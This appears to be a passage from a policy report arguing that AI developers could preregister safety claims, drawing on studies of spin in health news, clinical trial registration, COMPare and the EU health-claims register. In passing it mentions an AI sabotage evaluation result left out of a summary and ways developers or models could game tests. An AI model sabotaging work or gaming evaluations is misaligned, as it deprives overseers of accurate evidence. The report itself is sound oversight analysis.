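Cautious wording is useful only if it affects how readers judge a treatment. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, tested this with 900 members of an online community for patients and carers. They took 30 real news stories about drugs, all containing spin, and wrote a second version of each without it. Each participant read one version of one story and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

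| Research behind the story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials in people, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

The effects are large, and random assignment makes them more convincing than any result in the studies of news coverage. A later correction fixed mislabelled secondary results in a figure but didn't change these numbers.

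The results call for caution, partly because just over 1% of the more than 80,000 people invited took part, and most participants were women over 50. The versions without spin also contained new warnings. For animal and laboratory research, one suggested warning was that less than 1% of drugs tested this way are approved for patients. That is useful information in itself, so the trials don't show how much of the difference came from removing the spin and how much from adding the warnings.

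Spin can influence experts too. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes an earlier trial by Boutron and others in which cancer researchers read abstracts with and without spin. Spin raised their rating of the treatment by 0.71 points, a smaller effect than in the trials with patients. They also thought the spun studies were less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem and been influenced anyway.

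### Labels and newer experiments

Labelling a press release takes less work than editing every sentence in it. In 2018 the Science Media Centre, a UK organisation that helps journalists cover science, introduced voluntary labels for medical press releases (Times Higher Education, *Labelling system for press releases aims to reduce exaggeration*, 2018). Each label states whether the research is peer-reviewed, what type of study it is, and whether it involved people, animals or cells (Science Media Centre, *AMS press release labelling system for new medical research*, 2024). The Centre's guidance on the labels also includes the Cardiff group's rule on when to write "can" or "might".

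*The labelling system for medical research press releases* (Lethbridge) reports answers from 29 press officers to the centre's own survey. Most said the labels made little or no difference, though about 24% said the system had changed, or might have changed, a headline. One said that glancing at the label reminded them to soften words like "causes" if the study was only observational. This suggests that labels may help writers more than readers, since they make the writer identify the evidence before describing it.

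Readers often don't understand labels such as "preprint". The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints?* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,700 US adults who read news about preprints, papers that have not yet been through peer review. Only 30% could explain the term, or 17% with students excluded. Adding a definition to the article helped students but made little difference to everyone else.

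Experiments suggest that being candid about the limits of research need not reduce readers' trust. *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage* (Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2025) found that readers noticed when a story said the research was a preprint, but neither that disclosure nor words like "may" directly changed their trust in the scientists or their intention to get a booster vaccine. *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2025) also found no overall effect of disclosure, though disclosure had some benefits among readers who noticed it.

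SciComm Bites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* summarises an experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke (2022) on news about genetics and the brain. Admitting uncertainty made the news more credible only when the scientists whose research was being reported did so themselves. If this holds elsewhere, a company could gain credibility by stating its own doubts before a critic does.

There is much less research on news about AI. In *The hype effect*, 622 people in the US each watched one of ten video segments on self-driving cars or finance, with different amounts of hype. Hype had little direct effect on how credible they found scientists. Viewers may have seen through the hype, or they may have believed it and seen no reason to trust the scientists less. To find out which, the researchers would have to ask viewers what they thought the technology could do, as Boutron and colleagues did with drugs.

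Labels can also backfire. Lin and Zhang tested labels telling 433 readers that AI had written a science text, and found that the labels made correct information less credible and false information more credible. These labels described who wrote the text, not how strong the evidence was, but the result shows why a company or regulator should test a label on readers before relying on it.

### What transfers to a developer's announcement

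The most transferable finding is that the wording of the original announcement matters. Many people read a developer's launch post directly, without a journalist who might tone it down. When journalists write about it, they probably repeat its strongest claims, as health reporters do. The rule on causal verbs also has a rough equivalent for AI developers. A company that tested a model for a dangerous skill and didn't find it could write that the model "did not do this in our tests" instead of "cannot do this".

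The argument about lost coverage is even weaker for AI companies. About half of the health releases got no coverage, so press officers had some reason to worry about a dull headline. Reporters will cover a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic however carefully the company describes it.

Sumner and colleagues blamed exaggeration partly on competition between universities. An AI developer, unlike a university press office, has a product to sell, and it faces much stronger pressure from customers and investors. Volunteers at universities, journals and funders rejected 41% of the suggestions for their main claims, and a company preparing a launch might well reject more. A voluntary scheme would at least need to publish how many suggestions the company rejected.

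A study design is also much easier to code than an argument about risk, because nearly everyone can agree on whether researchers ran an experiment. In 2014 the Cardiff coders scored 0.88 for agreement, compared with about 0.6 on the same scale in Zhu's study of AI safety frameworks. An editor cannot use a table of approved verbs to decide whether "very low" is the right description of a risk estimated from staff surveys, benchmark trends and judgment.

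Cautious wording can mislead in a safety claim. A health writer who changes "increases cancer risk" to "may increase cancer risk" makes a weaker claim. A developer can hedge a danger as well as a benefit, and "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents" may sound more reassuring than the evidence justifies. Editors would have to check for understatement too, and for missing facts, such as the 14% sabotage result that Anthropic left out of its executive summary. A rule about verbs wouldn't reveal such omissions.

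Finally, the press office can compare its release with a peer-reviewed journal article, whereas a developer's announcement usually summarises a system card that the same company wrote. Comparing the announcement with the card would catch a headline that goes beyond the card, but it would miss overclaims in the card itself, just as the Cardiff method missed those in the 40% of articles that already contained them.

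A developer couldn't easily repeat the Cardiff trial, because a single developer makes far fewer announcements than nine press offices, and even 312 releases were too few. It could instead randomise readers, as Boutron and colleagues did. They calculated that each of their trials needed 266 readings to detect a moderate effect. A company could show half of a group that size its draft summary and the other half the detailed findings, then ask both halves how likely they think the model is to cause serious harm. If readers of the summary were much less worried, the company would know before publication that its summary was too reassuring.

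## Registers that fix claims in advance: clinical trials and EU health claims

Adams and colleagues registered the plan for their press-release trial before anyone knew the result, so readers can check whether they changed their measure of success after seeing the data. The European Union runs another kind of register for food, which lists the only health claims that companies may make in advertising. AI developers could borrow from both, but each has worked badly where nobody did the necessary checks.

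### What trial registration prevents

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The researchers should name one or two of them as primary outcomes, which decide whether the treatment worked. Suppose a drug has no effect and they measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does so is

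1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Researchers who choose the primary outcome afterwards can therefore often report success for a useless drug, even though every number in their paper is correct. Registration prevents this by making them enter their outcomes in a public, dated record at the start.

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) gives medical journals most of the credit for getting researchers to use such registers, because the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in 2005 that they would no longer consider unregistered trials.

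In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined how results changed around the time registration was introduced. They studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
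| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later group. Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If the researchers had been free to pick their primary outcome at the end, 12 to 14 of the trials could have reported success, depending on whether the twelve include the two that succeeded on their registered primary outcome. That rate of 48% to 56% is almost the same as the old one.

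Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall in positive results. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective treatments is an unlikely cause. Closer ties to industry should have produced more positive results. The researchers could not rule out that ordinary care had improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become much more involved in running the trials.

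Based on a rough sorting of their list of trials, changes in what the trials measured account for little of the drop. Many early trials measured things like blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, which are easier to change than death rates. But among trials that counted deaths or disease, 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

A bigger problem is that every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design can't show cause. Twelve of the later trials also received their first funding before 1997, when the register did not yet exist, so those researchers can't have registered at the start. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end.

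Psychologists have a stricter version called a registered report. A journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results, so neither the researchers nor the editors can select for positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

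The 96% figure is hard to believe on its own, because even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would come out positive only 80% of the time. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the gap is that registered reports reduce selective publication and false positives. However, researchers chose the format themselves and may prefer it for ideas they doubt or for repeating other people's studies, which could explain some of the 52-point gap.

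### COMPare: what happens when nobody checks

Registration is useful only if someone compares the published paper with the register. In late 2015, Goldacre and colleagues did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They looked up the outcomes that researchers had specified before starting, using the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) or, failing that, the register. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if they declare and explain the changes, so the team counted only undeclared changes.

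Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The papers reported only 55% of the secondary outcomes that researchers had specified, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. In 19% of the trials, the paper left out a primary outcome altogether. The team did not judge how much each discrepancy mattered, so 87% should not be read as the share of trials with wrong conclusions.

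The team sent the journal a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5, all online and some in print |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2, online |

Only the BMJ formally corrected a trial's misreported outcomes, and it did so for one of the two misreported trials it had published. The New England Journal wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial. JAMA thought inaccurate entries were more a problem for the people who run the registers.

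Editors at the Annals argued more persuasively that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor ones. Specifying them matters, they wrote, but "it is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to allow changes, as CONSORT does, but not to leave them undisclosed.

Goldacre and colleagues were judging a dispute about their own work, so it helps that they published all their coding sheets. They acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. The New England Journal gave reporters a list of nine supposed errors, and the team concluded that the journal was wrong about all nine.

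The journals had enforced trial registration, which is easy to check, but had mostly neglected to check whether the paper matched its register entry. Still, without the registers and protocols, the team would have had nothing to compare the papers with.

### How the EU authorises a health claim

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) set up a public register of nutrition and health claims about food. Companies may not use a health claim unless the EU has authorised it. A new claim normally goes through four steps:

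1. A company sends a national authority its proposed wording, the studies behind it and other relevant studies.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) checks whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the wording meets the rules.
3. The European Commission decides, and must explain any departure from EFSA's opinion.
4. The Commission lists the claim in the register as authorised, with conditions of use, or as rejected, with reasons.

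One company wanted to advertise that "Daily creatine supplementation can contribute to improved cognitive function". EFSA concluded in November 2024 that the data did not establish cause and effect, and *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/1118* (2026) refused the claim in May 2026. The company had hedged with "can contribute to", so an editor who checked only for cautious wording might have approved the claim.

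The conditions attached to a claim matter as much as its wording. The European Commission's *EU Register on nutrition and health claims* (2013) includes an authorised claim that a wheat fibre reduces the rise in blood sugar after a meal. A food can carry this claim only if it has at least 8 grams of the fibre per 100 grams of available carbohydrate, and the company must tell customers to eat the fibre as part of the meal. An AI developer could similarly state that a safety claim holds only with certain safeguards switched on.

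People often misread how many claims passed. EU countries submitted 44,000, which officials merged into a list of about 4,600, according to EUbusiness. The European Court of Auditors' *Food labelling in the EU* (2024) puts the merged list at 4,637 claims and the number permitted in 2012 at 222, which looks like a pass rate of 5%. But the 222 represent about 500 entries on the list, and 2,078 claims about plants are still on hold. If those were all on the same list, the pass rate among the claims that got a decision was about

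500 / (4,637 − 2,078) ≈ 20%

EFSA's *Health claims* reports that more than 70% of the claims EFSA evaluated failed for lack of evidence. The EU register lists rejected claims as well as authorised ones, and a journalist or competitor can look up why the EU turned a claim down. In March 2023, Jukes, of the University of Reading, counted 2,014 rejected claims of the main type and 242 authorised ones.

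### The plant claims that nobody assessed

The Commission stopped assessing claims about plant substances because the human studies needed to judge them did not exist. The claims have been pending since 2010, although claims without evidence are normally rejected, and companies can go on using many of them on their own responsibility. The auditors found that consumers therefore see claims that have had no scientific assessment, and that countries handle these claims differently. Belgium checks them against an indicative list, while Italy and Lithuania have no list.

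The result can be arbitrary, as a German court case shows. A company advertised a supplement with "Mood-enhancing saffron extract" and similar claims about melon juice. In *Novel Nutriology GmbH v Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that companies can't use health claims about plant substances that haven't been assessed, unless transitional rules cover them. For claims about mood, those rules required an application before January 19, 2008. The saffron application dated from January 2009, and nobody had applied for the melon juice claims.

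So whether a company may say that a plant improves mood can depend on when someone filed a form rather than on whether the plant works. A claim filed too late can be neither used nor assessed. The auditors asked the Commission to deal with the plant claims by 2027, and the Commission accepted the recommendation in its reply, *Food labelling in the EU* (2024). Patrick Coppens of the trade body Food Supplements Europe said in *European supplement regulations to watch in 2026* (NutraIngredients, 2026) that harmonised rules were likely to be impossible because national views differ so much.

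The designers of a similar register for AI have to decide whether developers can use claims that nobody has assessed. Slow review helps the companies with the weakest evidence if developers can use these claims freely, but it also blocks true statements if they can't use them at all.

### Preregistration in AI so far

No AI developer or regulator appears to run a public register of safety claims. The closest equivalents are some proposals and a few preregistered experiments by researchers.

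*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports the most useful experiment for this purpose. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result, and researchers who use language models can do it by switching models or settings. The team tested 14 existing models, then publicly committed to its data, 11 configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a rule for which future models would count. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI later met that rule. The team could not have chosen thresholds to suit these models' results, because none of the six existed when it registered the test.

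*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its pass criteria before collecting data, on the grounds that criteria in ordinary language are easy to reword after an inconvenient result. Its software stopped if a company's service returned a model version other than the registered one. This check would solve the problem of unclear model names in OpenAI's GPT-5 card.

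Neither experiment tested whether a model is dangerous. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) comes closer with a preregistered plan to test rules that would block the release of unsafe systems, but nobody has carried it out yet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that organisations doing high-risk AI research register their plans with the authorities. Forbidden research could then happen only if an official made a mistake or the researchers avoided registration, which is "itself a flagrant violation". The same reasoning applies to claims, because noticing that a claim is missing from a register is much easier than showing that it is exaggerated.

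AI developers currently have more freedom than these registers allow. OpenAI told METR that it had pre-registered its biology thresholds internally, but outsiders can't see them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that may, with its board's approval, raise its published threshold or change its benchmarks. A register could allow such changes but would show whether the company made them before or after it saw a model's score.

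### An entry for one real claim

Anthropic's August 2026 statement about how much AI was speeding up its research is a good claim to try, because it has a numerical threshold and METR later reviewed it. A register entry for it could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | AI has made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Scope | Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026 |
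| Threshold | Capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research |
| Test | Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a list of the models included, the dates of the earlier period and the method for fitting the trend |
| Date fixed | One date for the threshold and one for the test, both before Anthropic calculated the result |
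| Evidence | A central estimate just below 2, with a range, and a note of anything confidential |
| Reviewer | METR, which read the private report, with the terms of its access and any redactions |
| Status | Disputed: METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold |

The test field would have helped most, because "the fastest sustained rate" doesn't specify which months to compare with, and the result depends on that choice. If the register had included the dates, Anthropic and METR could not have disagreed about the baseline, though they could still have disagreed about what caused the acceleration.

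Anthropic could also have followed the EU's example and registered a sentence for each possible result: "not yet by a factor of 2" if the whole range lay below 2, "we may have reached a factor of 2" if the range included 2, and "we have passed it" if the whole range lay above 2. Given the doubts in its private report, Anthropic would have had to publish "we may have reached a factor of 2".

No test could settle some claims, such as "The risk of catastrophe is very low," so their entries could record only the company's grounds and what would change its mind. Readers could at least see from the blank test field that the statement is a judgment.

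### Objections and replies

Tests go out of date within months, which is a strong argument against the EU's method. The Commission took 18 months after EFSA's opinion to reject the creatine claim, and an AI developer may replace its model in that time. Recording a test in advance is much faster, since the developer only has to file what it has already decided. The p-hacking experiment also shows that one protocol can cover several later models from competing companies. If a test becomes too easy, the developer can replace it and give a dated reason, as CONSORT allows. But it should do this before running the new test, because otherwise the register will only record how the developer moved the threshold.

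Some tests have to stay secret because developers might train on published questions, accidentally or deliberately, and because some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. A developer could instead publish a hash, the short code that Zhu used to show whether a file had changed, and later give the file to a reviewer, such as the confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose. But a company could register ten files with ten thresholds and reveal only the convenient one, so the register would have to allow a single current entry per claim and keep the old ones. Medicine has a similar problem. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol.

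Companies could game a register by setting easy thresholds, or by running a test privately and registering it once they know the model will pass. Outside experts can object to an easy threshold if they see it before testing, as METR suggested. Private test runs are harder to prevent. Registering before training begins and letting a reviewer check the company's logs for earlier runs would both help, but they depend on the company's honesty or on deep access.

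A company could also avoid the register by making vague claims. EU food law addresses this by requiring a general reference to good health to come with a specific authorised claim. A similar rule for AI would require a developer that called a model "our safest yet" to cite a registered result. A legal ban on unregistered statements would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States, so the rule might have to be voluntary there. The rule should cover only reassurances, so that a developer that discovers a danger can warn people without waiting for a register entry.

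COMPare suggests that the hardest part of using a register would be finding someone to compare published claims with the registered ones. By one count, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card contains 74 claims, which would take nearly two working weeks to check even at an hour each. A register could start with the few claims that decide whether a developer needs stronger safeguards. Medical journals could refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but nobody has that power over system cards. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could check register entries against a company's internal records if the state or the developer asked them to.
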